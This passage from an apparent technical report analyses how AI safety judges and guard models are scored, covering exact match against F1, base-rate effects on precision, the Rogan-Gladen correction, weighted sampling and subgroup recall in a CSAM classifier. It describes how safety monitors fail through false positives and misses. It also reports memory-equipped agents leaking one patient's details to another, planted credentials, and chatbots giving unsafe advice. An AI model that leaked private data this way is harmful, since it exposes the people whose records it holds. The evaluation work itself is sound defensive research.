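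The next policy adds rule 18, an exception that waives rule 17 if the user mentions children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk. The chatbot must then describe a way to verify parental consent. It doesn't, so rule 18 replaces rule 17 on the reference list. The policy also adds a condition to rule 7, which normally allows code examples if the chatbot recommends professional advice. If the user asks for code and cites a tight deadline, the chatbot must also warn about legal penalties. It doesn't give this warning, so the list also includes rule 7.

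The reference list changes from rules 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17 to rules 4, 7, 8, 9, 13, 18 and 20. A judge that ignored the exceptions and conditions would still give the old list. It would score 100% on the independent rules but have an F1 of only 46% on the new policy.

In the fictional version, the same conversation falls under an "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol". One of its terms, "Lapsed Standing", applies once the chatbot has given usable instructions and the user has revealed that the organization lacks the required registration.

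Language models wrote the conversations and policies. For each policy, three models other than its writer voted on whether the chatbot broke each rule, and the majority decided the reference label. In the fictional frameworks, a model had to pass a short quiz on the invented terms before its vote counted. Human experts checked random samples and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would score only about 72% on exact match for 16-rule policies.

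### The matching rate and the disagreement rate

*SafePyramid* reports two main scores. The rule matching rate (RMR) gives credit for lists that are nearly right. At a threshold τ, a case passes if it has at most (1 − τ) × |G| wrongly added rules and at most (1 − τ) × |G| missing rules. The overall RMR averages the pass rates at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the rate at 1.0 is the exact-match rate.

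For a case with six broken rules, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 allow one added rule and one missing rule, while 0.9 and 1.0 allow no errors. A list with one rule swapped for another therefore gets half credit. GPT-5.5, the model with the best overall matching rate, passed 84.8% of the independent-rule cases at 0.8 and 54.0% at 1.0. About 31% of cases therefore passed at 0.8 but not at 1.0, and since none of these cases has more than eight broken rules, the model's list in each had at most one added rule and one missing rule.

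The rule disagreement rate (RDR) pools the errors from all cases:

RDR = sum of (FP + FN) / sum of |P ∪ G|

Every rule in P ∪ G is a true positive, a false positive or a false negative, so the denominator is TP + FP + FN. That makes the disagreement rate one minus the pooled Jaccard overlap, J:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 1 − RDR

Micro-F1 follows by dividing the top and bottom of its formula by TP + FP + FN:

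Micro-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2J / (1 + J)

For the two pharmacy replies, the pooled Jaccard overlap of 50% converts to the pooled F1 of 66.7%. The conversion also works for a single reply, but not for averages across replies. The average Jaccard overlap of 66.7% would convert to an F1 of 80%, but the actual average F1 is 75%.

The micro-F1 values below are calculated from the published disagreement rates and do not appear in the paper.

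| Model and policy type | Exact match | Disagreement rate | Micro-F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, independent rules | 54.0% | 10.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.5, exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 15.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5, fictional frameworks | 12.9% | 30.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7, independent rules | 58.1% | 9.4% | 95.1% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7, exceptions and conditions | 30.4% | 20.9% | 88.3% |
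| Claude-Opus-4.7, fictional frameworks | 13.7% | 36.8% | 77.5% |

The same answers can score about 95% on F1 and 54% on exact match because an exact match requires about 16 correct decisions per case. GPT-5.5's disagreement rate on independent rules works out to about 0.6 errors per conversation, or an error on 3.7% of rules. If errors were independent of one another, GPT-5.5 would get all 16 rules right about 55% of the time, close to the actual 54.0%.

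With exceptions and conditions, GPT-5.5 makes about one error per conversation. There are now 29 rules, so the error rate per rule is still about 3.7%. The longer policies alone would therefore cause roughly the observed drop in exact match, from 54.0% to 35.3%. The added rules could still be harder. A condition never goes on the reference list itself, so conditions may be easy decisions that mask a higher error rate on other rules. In the fictional frameworks, the error rate rises to between 6% and 9% of rules, so length alone can't explain the results there.

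The two scores can also rank models differently. On fictional frameworks, Claude-Opus-4.7 got slightly more lists completely right than GPT-5.5, but its F1 was four points lower because its remaining lists had more errors. F1 is more useful when a person will review and correct each list, while exact match is more useful when the list goes straight into a notice that must be completely correct.

### Which rules the models get wrong

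With independent rules, most errors involve rules that bear directly on what the chatbot did, and few come from distractors. The usual mistake is matching words without checking who said what. In one case, the policy forbids suggesting that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing enough of a paper. The chatbot said that "some might argue" for giving the AI credit, but that most guidelines don't allow it to be an author. GPT-5.5 still flagged the rule as broken. *SafePyramid* attributes 54% of the sampled GPT-5.5 errors on such rules to this kind of matching.

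Once the policy includes exceptions, they become the main source of errors for most models. Models often apply an exception after seeing one phrase that fits it, and overlook other parts of the conversation that rule it out. The model may then make two errors, listing the exception as broken and leaving out the rule it wrongly treats as waived.

Errors on conditions become more common in the fictional frameworks, especially for weaker models. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed conditions at a rate of 2% per case under ordinary exceptions and conditions, and 26% under fictional frameworks. For example, in a conversation about armed guards at solar farms, GPT-5.5 correctly listed rule 16 under the ordinary policy and left out the condition that tightened it. Under the fictional policy, it listed rule 16 and two conditions that tighten it.

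Those two extra entries matter less to an auditor than their effect on the score suggests. GPT-5.5 correctly found that the chatbot broke rule 16 but recorded the finding incorrectly. Its list for that case has an F1 of 70.6%, which would be 80% without the two conditions. The list also omits two broken rules, which is a more serious failure, but F1 gives a missed rule and an extra condition the same weight.

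### Judging one rule at a time

*SafePyramid* also tests judges on one rule at a time, then combines the yes-or-no answers into a list. This lets it include guard models that cannot output a list. It also changes the task, because the evaluators supply each rule with the relevant parts of the policy, so the judge no longer has to find which exceptions and conditions apply.

| Exact match | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional frameworks |
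|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, full policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

The two GPT-OSS-Safeguard models gain little on independent rules but a great deal when exceptions and conditions apply. This suggests they can apply a rule fairly well once someone has assembled the relevant text, but struggle to piece together a long policy themselves. GPT-5.5 gains 16 points on exceptions and conditions, much less than the larger guard model's 40, and it does worse on independent rules.

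Fictional frameworks remain difficult even when the guard model checks one rule at a time. The larger model's disagreement rate there falls from 67.7% to 32.0%, equivalent to a rise in micro-F1 from 49% to 81%, but it still gets only 8.0% of lists exactly right. This method also needs a separate call for each rule, so a 33-rule policy takes 33 calls per conversation.

Among the small guard models that can only answer yes or no, FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B averaged 11.4% exact match across the three policy types, DynaGuard-8B averaged 2.2%, and ShieldLM-14B-Qwen matched almost no lists.

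### Why AdaGuard's exact match is higher than its F1

Exact match is far below micro-F1 for every model in the first table of SafePyramid results. But AdaGuard-8B, which Feng and colleagues released in September 2026, scores higher on exact match (77.10%) than on micro-F1 (74.05%). It takes a record of what an AI agent did and a policy of 1 to 100 rules, and outputs an explanation and a list of broken rules.

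The difference comes from the compliant examples. The test set, AdaptiveSafety, has 500 compliant and 500 violating examples. AdaGuard-8B's published precision and recall for the yes-or-no judgement imply that it flagged 411 of the violating examples and 16 of the compliant ones. It therefore correctly gave an empty list of broken rules for the other 484 compliant examples, and each counts as an exact match.

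An exact match of 77.10% means 771 examples, of which 287 are from the violating half, so exact match on that half is only 57.4%. Removing the compliant examples could not lower micro-F1, because they can only add false positives. On violating examples alone, exact match is therefore at least 16 points below micro-F1. Exact match is also below micro-F1 in *SafePyramid*, where the conversations had to include problematic behaviour by the chatbot.

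A judge that never listed a rule would get 50% exact match on AdaptiveSafety and a micro-F1 of zero. The model Laya came close to this on DynaBench, a second test in which 276 of the 543 examples are compliant. Its software had cut every input short, and the model flagged only 2.25% of the violating examples. It still got 49.9% exact match, with a micro-F1 of 3.4%.

Compliant examples also account for much of AdaGuard's lead over GPT-5.2, which had an exact match of 52.7% on AdaptiveSafety. The lead is 24 points overall but only 10 points on the violating half, where GPT-5.2 matched 47.0% of the lists. GPT-5.2 found more of the violating examples but also flagged 208 compliant ones. AdaGuard had the advantage of training on 10,939 examples from the same dataset. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 led by 12 points, with an exact match of 82.9% against AdaGuard's 70.7%.

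AdaGuard's training reward also distinguishes exact lists from partial ones. An exact list gets 1. A valid list with wrong or missing rules gets its F1 minus 0.5, plus a quarter of a similar score that takes order into account. The pharmacy judge's list of rules 1 and 3 would get 0.125, before a small deduction for long answers. A list with five of six broken rules and nothing extra would get about 0.64. The model therefore learns from partial success but gains much more from getting the last rule right.

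### Refusals and invalid answers

Some models refuse to judge harmful conversations, and some give answers that an evaluator's software cannot read. *SafePyramid* leaves refusals out of its scores and reports how common they are. Feng and colleagues keep every example and count invalid answers as errors.

Whether refusals count as failures can change which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 has the highest average matching rate in *SafePyramid*, 54.2%, but it refused 7.9% of cases. Kimi-K2.6 scored 52.3% and refused 3.4%. If refusals counted as failures and were spread evenly across the three policy types, Kimi-K2.6 would lead with 50.5%, followed by Claude-Opus-4.7 with 50.2% and GPT-5.5 with 49.9%.

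On AdaptiveSafety, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave 103 invalid answers out of 1,000. Its exact match is 61.0% with those answers counted as errors and would be 68.0% if they were excluded. Feng and colleagues treat even a correct set of rules as invalid if the model lists them in a different order from the policy, so some of the invalid answers may have been formatting mistakes.

Invalid answers also affect the scores unevenly. On a violating example, an invalid answer counts as an empty list, so every broken rule is a false negative. On a compliant example, it counts as a false positive in the yes-or-no judgement and fails exact match, but it doesn't change the counts used to calculate micro-F1, so a model could give invalid answers on every compliant example without lowering that score.

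Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense for a guard model in deployment, because the conversation goes unjudged. Leaving refusals out is reasonable when the aim is to measure how well a model applies a policy, but only if the refusal rate appears beside the score. The refused cases may be the most harmful ones, so the remaining cases may not be representative.

### When the judge describes the violation in words

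Comparing written descriptions takes more judgement than comparing rule numbers, so *BabelSafe* uses GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus as judges. They accept different wording if the action, its target and any important conditions are the same. A description counts as correct only if all three models accept it.

Requiring all three models to agree makes false matches rare but rejects more correct descriptions. Suppose each model accepts 95% of correct descriptions and 10% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three would accept 86% of the correct descriptions and 0.1% of the wrong ones, while a majority vote would accept 99% of the correct ones and 2.8% of the wrong ones. The same judge's recall would therefore be 13 points lower if all three had to agree. In practice, models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller.

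*BabelSafe* also counts wrong rules differently from an ordinary set comparison. Naming the wrong rule on an unsafe example counts only as a false negative. A false positive occurs only when the judge names a rule on a safe example. A judge that flags all 100 unsafe examples but names the wrong rule for 40 of them, and names no rule on 100 safe examples, gets an F1 of 75% under this convention. If each wrong rule also counted as a false positive, the F1 would be 60%.

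The convention makes little difference for BabelGuard-7B, the guard model that the same researchers built. In one test, the model had to choose among three to six candidate rules for each input, with 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs of each type. On requests disguised as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, it recognized 92 of the unsafe inputs and named the right rule for 88, for a rule-level F1 of 87%. Counting the other four as false positives too would lower this to about 85%. On chatbot responses, it recognized only 43 of the 100 unsafe inputs but named the right rule for all 43, so the convention does not affect its F1 of 60%, which is low because of the missed violations.

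The matching rule matters more for the evidence scores in TRACE. Wu and colleagues count the words that a guard model's explanation shares with the reference passages, regardless of order. Only three of the guard families tested give explanations, and their scores ranged from 9.5% to 14.9%.

Word overlap with a reference passage is a poor test of whether a judge's explanation is right. Suppose the passage is "take two a day instead of one". The explanation "The chatbot told the customer to double her dose of a prescription medicine" identifies the violation, but it shares only "of" and "a" with the passage, so its F1 is 20%. The explanation "The chatbot insulted a customer instead of answering" is wrong, but it shares "a", "instead" and "of", so its F1 is 40%.

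Long explanations also have a low maximum score. If an explanation is ten times as long as the reference passage, its F1 cannot exceed about 18%, even if it quotes the whole passage. The low TRACE scores may therefore result more from guard models using their own words than from failing to find the right evidence. Asking each guard model to copy out the relevant passage would separate these two causes.

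TRACE also tests whether guard models can name the type of harm in a prompt from nine categories, which is closer to naming a broken rule. PolyGuard-8B was the best of the 18 models at judging whether prompts were unsafe, with an F1 of 91.2%, but scored 16.6% on naming the category. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scored 87.0% and 62.3% on the same two tasks. Some of PolyGuard's errors may come from having learned different categories, since an answer that is correct under those categories could still be wrong under TRACE's.

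## Rare violations and the judge in a study of agents with memory

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of violations than real traffic does. Half the examples in AdaptiveSafety break the policy, a far higher rate than a pharmacy would tolerate from its chatbot. When violations are rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if its false positive and false negative rates are no higher than they were in the test.

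### A judge checked on 855 pairs

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents become less safe as they build up memories of past work. Most of the agents were office assistants that answer email and keep notes on earlier messages. In one failure they describe, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a patient with diabetes. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply.

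The researchers compared eight memory designs. They loaded part of a message history into each design's memory, sent a fixed set of 40 test messages, and repeated this with longer histories. They also sent the same messages to an assistant without memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the reply with memory broke the rules, the reply without memory didn't, and the offending content matched something in the retrieved notes. For several designs, the rate of these violations rose to between 30% and 50% on two synthetic datasets. Some test messages had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot, so the researchers warn against treating the rates on those messages as estimates for everyday use.

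The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a prompt that defined the violations. To check it, the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 855 pairs of replies. Each pair contained one reply written with memory and one without, both to the same message. The paper credits the labels to "the human annotator" and reports agreement only between this annotator and the judge, so it's unclear how often a second person would have given the same labels.

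Among replies with memory, the judge missed 2 of 177 violations and wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe replies. Its reliability varied a lot between datasets. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Pairs | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 417 | 52 | 0 | 67% | 100% | 80% | about 17% |
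| University registrar | 252 | 58 | 2 | 47% | 96% | 63% | about 29% |
| Enron mailbox | 186 | 2 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 95% | about 1% |

Language models wrote the medical and registrar messages, while the third dataset uses real email from the energy company Enron. Across the whole check, the researchers sorted 159 disagreements by cause. In 78 of them, the judge had flagged routine office work. In 31, it cited information that wasn't in the reply, such as the lab results of a patient the reply never mentioned. In another 26, it mistook people's own information for someone else's. For example, when a student asked about his graduation, the judge flagged the reply for telling him his own academic status.

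### How rarity lowers precision and F1

The researchers also published counts for each type of violation. For breaches of confidentiality, the judge had 61 true positives, 95 false positives, 1 false negative and 698 true negatives. These counts give a recall of 98.4%, a false-positive rate of 12.0% and a base rate of 7.3%.

Precision follows from those three numbers. Call recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b. Among N replies there are b × N violations, and the judge flags r × b × N of them. There are (1 − b) × N compliant replies, and it flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

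Precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For confidentiality, this is 0.0713 / (0.0713 + 0.1111), or 39.1%. The same substitution works for F1:

F1 = 2 × r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b) + b)

The next table shows how the judge would perform on 100,000 replies at different base rates if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. The precision and F1 in the study's row come from the paper, and the other figures were calculated for this report.

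| Base rate | Violations | Caught | Wrong flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 49,194 | 5,990 | 89.1% | 94% |
| 7.3% (the study) | 7,251 | 7,135 | 11,111 | 39.1% | 56% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 984 | 11,860 | 7.7% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 98 | 11,968 | 0.8% | 2% |

When the share of violations falls from the study's base rate to 0.1%, the number of wrong flags hardly changes, because almost all the replies were already compliant. The number of correct flags drops from 7,135 to 98. F1 falls from 94% to 2%, and a reader who saw only those two scores would probably not realize they came from the same judge.

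A flag multiplies the odds that a reply is a violation by r / f, which is 8.2 for this judge. At a base rate of 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 8.2 to 1. At 0.1%, they start at 1 to 999 and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 122. Most of the judge's flags are wrong when the base rate is below 10.9%.

At a base rate of 0.1%, better recall would hardly help, since a judge with perfect recall would catch only two more violations. For half its flags to be correct at that base rate, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, roughly 120 times lower than its current rate. A higher threshold might reduce the false-positive rate part of the way to that level, but it would also lower recall somewhat.

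The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when violations become rarer, which they may not. Everyday traffic could contain more obviously harmless replies, which would lower the judge's false-positive rate, or more of the routine office work that this judge tends to flag, which would raise it. The false-positive rate ranged from about 1% on the Enron mailbox to 29% on the registrar's messages, so the type of message can matter as much as the base rate.

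### Precision at assumed base rates

Evaluators can report the precision they expect in deployment if they state the base rate they assume. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for judges that predict whether an AI agent's plan will end in an unethical act. The judges see only the early steps, which each look acceptable on their own. The benchmark pairs each unethical plan with an ethical one for the same task, so half the plans are violations.

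The researchers assume a base rate of 8% in deployment, roughly the share of malicious requests in studies of real chatbot use. They acknowledge that the rate of malicious requests differs from the rate at which models misbehave, and use the figure only as the closest stand-in.

| Model | F1 on the balanced test | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 83.9% | 13.9% | 34.9% |
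| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 72.7% | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 62.7% | 44.5% | 82.8% |

Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 on the balanced test of any model except GPT-5-mini, which had written the plans. At a base rate of 8%, however, about two thirds of Gemma's flags would be wrong, and its F1 would fall to about 50%. GPT-5.4's F1 would stay at about 82%, because it had no false positives. Of the two Qwen models, the one that reasons before answering had the lower F1 on the balanced test, but at the 8% base rate its flags would be correct almost twice as often as the other's.

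The researchers called a judge informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical plans and had a precision of at least 70% at the assumed base rate. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions.

GPT-5.4's precision of 100% may not hold when violations are rarer. When a judge makes no mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3 / n. Even if GPT-5.4 had flagged none of 1,000 ethical plans, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, its precision would be about 95% at a base rate of 8%, but only 19% at a base rate of 0.1%. A test with a few hundred compliant examples can't establish that a judge will have high precision when violations are that rare.

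In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) work through a similar problem for software that interrupts calls from impersonators. Their hypothetical deployment has 100,000 interactions and a defence that always stops 90% of attacks.

| Base rate | Share of legitimate interactions interrupted | False alarms | Attacks stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 990 | 900 of 1,000 | 47.6% |
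| 0.1% | 1% | 999 | 90 of 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 of 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.9% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, the defence has to interrupt legitimate calls a tenth as often to keep about the same precision. For a given detector, the area under the ROC curve would be the same at all three base rates, so it would not reflect the fall in precision as attacks become rarer.

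A precision of 8.3% means about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. Ho and colleagues suggest that this could be worthwhile if a false alarm only means calling someone back before a large transfer, but less so if it blocks a routine call. They recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, because the true one is rarely known. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share. If the benign cases in a test were deliberately difficult, the defence may interrupt ordinary calls less often than the test results suggest.

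### How wrong flags change a reported violation rate

The share of outputs that the judge flags is the simplest estimate of how common violations are. In the memory study, this estimate works well for some types of violation and badly for others. The rates and F1 percentages here come from the published counts for replies with memory.

| Type | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | F1 | Rate from the judge | Rate from the labels |
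|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 61 | 95 | 1 | 698 | 56% | 18.2% | 7.3% |
| Authorization | 55 | 26 | 9 | 765 | 76% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Appropriateness | 12 | 3 | 4 | 836 | 77% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Consistency | 33 | 8 | 7 | 807 | 81% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

Someone who relied on the judge would report that 18.2% of replies breached confidentiality, when the rate according to the labels was 7.3%. For appropriateness, which covers problems such as a hostile tone, the judge's rate is almost right. It flagged 15 replies, close to the actual 16 violations, but only because its three wrong flags nearly offset its four misses.

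F1 is a poor guide to which violation rates to trust. Authorization, which covers violations such as promises the assistant had no authority to make, has almost the same F1 as appropriateness. But the judge flagged 81 replies for authorization when there were 64 violations, so the measured rate is 27% too high.

There is a simple reason for this. The number of flags is TP / precision, and the number of violations is TP / recall, so:

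Reported rate / true rate = recall / precision

For confidentiality, recall divided by precision is 98.4% / 39.1% = 2.5, so the reported violation rate is 2.5 times the true rate. Swapping precision and recall would leave F1 unchanged, but the reported rate would then be too low by the same factor. An auditor who publishes a violation rate therefore needs to give both precision and recall.

The auditor also cannot assume that errors that canceled out in one test will do so in another. The appropriateness judge has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 0.36%. If 10% of replies were violations, it would flag 7.8% of replies, because misses would outnumber wrong flags. If 0.1% were violations, it would flag 0.43%, more than four times the true rate.

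### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If r and f are known, the auditor can work backwards from the reported rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, apply it to language models that label posts on Pinterest. The judge flags a share r of the violations and a share f of everything else, so:

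Reported rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

For confidentiality, the corrected rate is (18.25% − 11.98%) / (98.39% − 11.98%), or 7.3%. This has to match the rate in the labels, because r and f came from the same 855 replies. The correction is useful for new replies that nobody has labelled. If the judge flagged 1,500 of 10,000 new replies and its error rates hadn't changed, the corrected rate would be 3.5%, or about 350 violations.

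Dobi and colleagues point out that wrong flags matter more than misses when violations are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and a judge has a recall of 90%. With no wrong flags, the measured rate would be 0.09%, which is 10% too low. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would be 0.19%, which is 90% too high. They therefore adjust their prompts to minimize wrong flags while keeping recall at or above a minimum.

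### When the correction fails

The correction can be badly wrong if the error rates come from a different kind of data. Across all replies with memory, the judge has a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 16.5%. The next table applies these pooled rates to each dataset separately. The results are approximate because the published precision figures are rounded.

| Dataset | Rate from the judge | Rate after pooled correction | Rate from the labels |
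|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 38% | 26% | 25% |
| University registrar | 43% | 33% | 21% |
| Enron mailbox | 11% | −7% | 10% |

The pooled rates work for the medical messages, where the false-positive rate happens to be close to the average. They leave the registrar's rate much too high, at 33%, and the error is easy to miss because that figure is plausible. For the Enron mailbox, they turn a nearly correct estimate into an impossible negative number, because they imply more wrong flags than the judge raised there in total.

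A small validation sample can make the corrected estimate too imprecise, even when the validation data match the data being audited. The confidentiality judge's false-positive rate comes from 793 compliant replies, so its 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. That is tolerable if the true violation rate is 7.3%, but if it were 0.1%, the corrected estimate could range from about −2.6% to 2.7%. Measuring this judge's false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 1.6 million labelled compliant replies. For a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15,000 would be enough. When violations are rare, it is usually better to find a judge with fewer false positives than to correct for many.

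The formula also becomes unreliable as r approaches f. If a judge flags 30% of violations and 25% of compliant replies, the denominator is 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 percentage points in the estimate. Even a successful correction applies only to the total, so a reviewer still can't use it to find which of the 156 confidentiality flags are the 95 wrong ones.

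### Could the judge have created the trend?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues report violation rates without this correction and describe them as upper bounds. For violations caused by memory, the judge-based procedure flagged all 81 cases that the annotator had labelled as violations and 80 that the annotator rejected, so it nearly doubled the rate in this sample. They argue that such false positives raise the rates at every memory length but can't produce an upward trend.

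The algebra supports the researchers' argument if r and f stay constant. The reported change is then (r − f) times the true change, so the judge would make the trend look slightly flatter than it is. But the false-positive rate may not be constant. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies (4.5%) without memory, and 16.5% with memory. In some of its mistakes, it also confused the content of the retrieved notes with that of the reply, which could happen more often with a longer history. The researchers argue that memory length makes no difference based on the kinds of errors the judge made, without giving separate error rates for short and long histories.

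They also point to the Enron mailbox, where the judge was wrong on 1.1% of replies with memory and the measured rates were between 5% and 15%. The 1.1% is the judge's error rate on whether a reply broke any rule. The measured rates describe violations caused by memory, and on that question about three of nine Enron flags were wrong.

In another experiment, they planted unique strings as credentials in the files of agents that write and run code, then searched the agents' outputs for those strings instead of using the judge. The violation rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. The judge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though it could still account for part of the trend's size among the office assistants.

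### Sampling when violations are rare

An auditor also has to find enough violations to count. If 0.1% of outputs violate the policy, a random sample of 2,000 will contain two violations on average. Reading only the outputs that look risky would turn up more, but the violation rate among them would be far higher than the rate among all outputs.

Dobi and colleagues describe a way around this that Pinterest has used daily for over a year. Existing safety models give each post a risk score, which is used only to make higher-scoring posts more likely to enter the sample. A language model then labels the sampled posts under a written policy. Each post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky posts.

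Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has sent 100,000 replies. A crude filter gives 10,000 of them a risk score of 10 and the other 90,000 a score of 1. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, 1,900 draws would include about 1,000 high-risk replies and 900 low-risk ones. Each high-risk draw represents 10 replies and each low-risk draw represents 100. If the judge finds 80 violations in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 80 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 900 violations, or 0.9% of all replies. Violations make up 4.3% of the sample before weighting. A simple random sample of the same size would contain about 17 violations instead of 81.

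Pinterest wants to know what share of views go to violating posts, so it also gives popular posts more weight. The sampling weight for a post with C views and a risk score of s is:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk scores matter, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Without that, violations that the risk models had overlooked might never enter the sample. If p is a post's chance of selection on each draw and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is:

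Estimated rate = sum of (C × Y / p) / sum of (C / p)

In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with violations in 0.5% of posts, using the scores narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the interval. With γ at 4, it was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few sampled posts carried most of the weight. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed almost unbiased but became less precise.

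None of this corrects the judge's mistakes. More sampling would narrow the interval around the reported rate, but in the earlier example that rate is 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%. Weighting can also magnify a mistake. In the pharmacy sample, one wrong flag on a low-risk reply adds 100 violations to the estimate, ten times as many as a wrong flag on a high-risk one. When Pinterest's rate jumps unexpectedly, staff rerun the labelling and send the flagged posts that most affect the rate to policy experts.

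To estimate the judge's recall r and false-positive rate f, people check a subsample drawn with the same weighting. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported violation rate. The confidentiality judge's false-positive rate is about two thirds of its reported violation rate.

### Half the flags for the same number of finds

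Two judges can sometimes be compared even when nobody can publish a base rate or an absolute count. OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes a model's training, performance and limits, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The classifier screens both user-uploaded and AI-generated images. OpenAI developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that runs a national reporting line, and offers it free to vetted organizations.

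According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on user uploads the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If correct flags stay constant and total flags fall to 52% of their old number, precision is multiplied by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. This matches OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

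Recall is about the same for both tools, but the comparison doesn't show how high it is. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, and the new one flagged 520, of which 200 were also abusive. Precision rises from 20% to 38%. If the uploads contained 250 abusive images, both tools have a recall of 80%, and F1 rises from 32% to 52%. If they contained 2,000, recall is 10% for both, and F1 rises only from 13% to 16%. Telling these cases apart would require labels for a sample of the images that neither tool flagged.

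The improvement is valuable to reviewers in either case because they look at about half as many images to find the same amount of abuse, but it doesn't help the children in images that both tools miss.

Early users of the classifier reported figures that measure different things. Reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is its precision for those flags. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is its recall for one kind of content. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that share also depends on the company's rules for banning users. Precision depends on how much abusive material a platform receives, so another company shouldn't expect the same precision as fal.

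### Recall for different groups

A single recall figure can also hide large differences between the groups of people a policy is meant to protect. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates of 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups.

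Pooled recall could easily hide this. If a tenth of the abusive images in a test had the tag, and recall was 88% for all the others, overall recall would be 85.3%. That is within the range for the other groups, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and call on it to investigate the cause and show improvement. Developers of competing classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better. The article also notes that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that the gap would carry over to real use only if the test images resemble real cases. Fixing the gap may also depend on other organizations, since OpenAI relies on them for its data.

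The gap would also distort estimates of how much abuse affects each group. Suppose there are 10,000 abusive images, 1,000 of them tagged as Black, with the same recall figures and no wrong flags. The classifier finds 613 of the tagged images and 7,920 of the others. Dividing both counts by the pooled recall of 85.3% gives the correct total of 10,000, but puts the number of tagged images at about 720 instead of 1,000. Only dividing each count by its own group's recall would give the right split.

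## Wrong labels in safety benchmarks and the HaloGuard review

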